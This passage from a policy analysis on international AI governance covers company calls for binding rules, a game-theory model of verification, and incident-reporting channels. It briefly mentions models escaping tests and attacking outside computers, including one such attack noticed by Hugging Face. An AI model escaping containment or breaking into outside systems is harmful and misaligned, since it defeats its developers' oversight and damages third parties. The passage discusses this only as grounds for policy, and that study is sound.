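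Other governments have moved further toward common rules. Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, while China signed it. In November 2026, Britain signed a Paris text with more demanding safety commitments. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, according to Stanciuc. The United States and China are both G20 members, so this would at least put the proposal before the two governments that matter most.

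### Company leaders who ask for binding rules

Surprisingly, some support comes from within the AI companies. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national rules based on capability, and for "compatible international approaches" to deciding when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

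Lehane's request is more urgent than OpenAI's 2023 statement but less ambitious about institutions. The founders had proposed an international authority with the power to inspect. Lehane asks for compatible standards, and thinks the United States must set credible standards at home before it can lead abroad. He wants the duties to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories, and does not want them to become a disguised policy on open weights. An international rule on publishing weights would therefore meet some resistance even from a company that supports regulation.

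Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation he outlines would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked on the same day for strict limits.

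Companies face much the same incentives as states. Each would like its competitors to be more careful but falls behind if it slows down alone, so a company that worries about safety has a good reason to want a law that binds everyone. A company might also ask for such a law just to hold back smaller competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

The details of a proposal help to distinguish these motives. A waiting period after each big advance, unlike an expensive licence, would burden the leading laboratories most. Under a purely American law, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to wait while Moonshot could catch up. A call for a waiting period is therefore more credible than a general appeal for regulation. But the companies can already slow down on their own, and Amodei said after the White House meeting that the aim was to "win safely".

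These appeals could make an agreement politically easier for an American president, who would not be overruling the country's leading developers by accepting common rules. They don't change China's incentives. No Chinese developer signed the Paris Declaration, and a law that slowed only American companies would give China some of what it wants from a treaty without requiring anything in return. American legislators could instead make the most burdensome duties, such as the waiting period, depend on China adopting similar ones.

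### Where agreement is most likely

The repeated game also shows which rules are easiest to keep. If compliance costs a state *c* and the rival's compliance is worth *b*, the required chance of detection is

*p* ≥ (*c*/(*b* − *c*)) × (1 − δ)/δ.

For the original rules, *c* is 2 and *b* is 3, so the required chance of detection is 22% when δ is 0.9. A duty to warn the other government when a model escapes a test and attacks outside computers would slow neither side's research much, so *c* might be 0.5 and *b* might be 1.5. The required chance of detection would then fall to about 6%. The real chance may be much higher, because a victim will often notice such an attack anyway, as Hugging Face did.

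Governments and companies have converged on incident reporting. The leaders behind the Call want shared reports of serious incidents. The Paris signatories want to classify incidents the same way and exchange early warnings. Lehane would require developers to notify anyone whose protected systems their models had broken into during development or testing. The only mechanism that the United States and China have agreed to set up is a channel for AI incidents.

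A rule on containing tests would be a natural next step, since both states would give up little by accepting it. A rule requiring tests before developers publish a model's weights would be harder to agree on, because Chinese developers compete largely through open models, but outsiders could check compliance fairly well. Limits on training would require both states to give up the most and are the hardest to verify.

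Two states could run an incident channel without telling anyone else what they learn. Kenya's president signed the Call, but his government is not part of the channel between the United States and China. If an American developer found a serious fault in a model that Kenyan hospitals use, China might hear about it before Kenya did.
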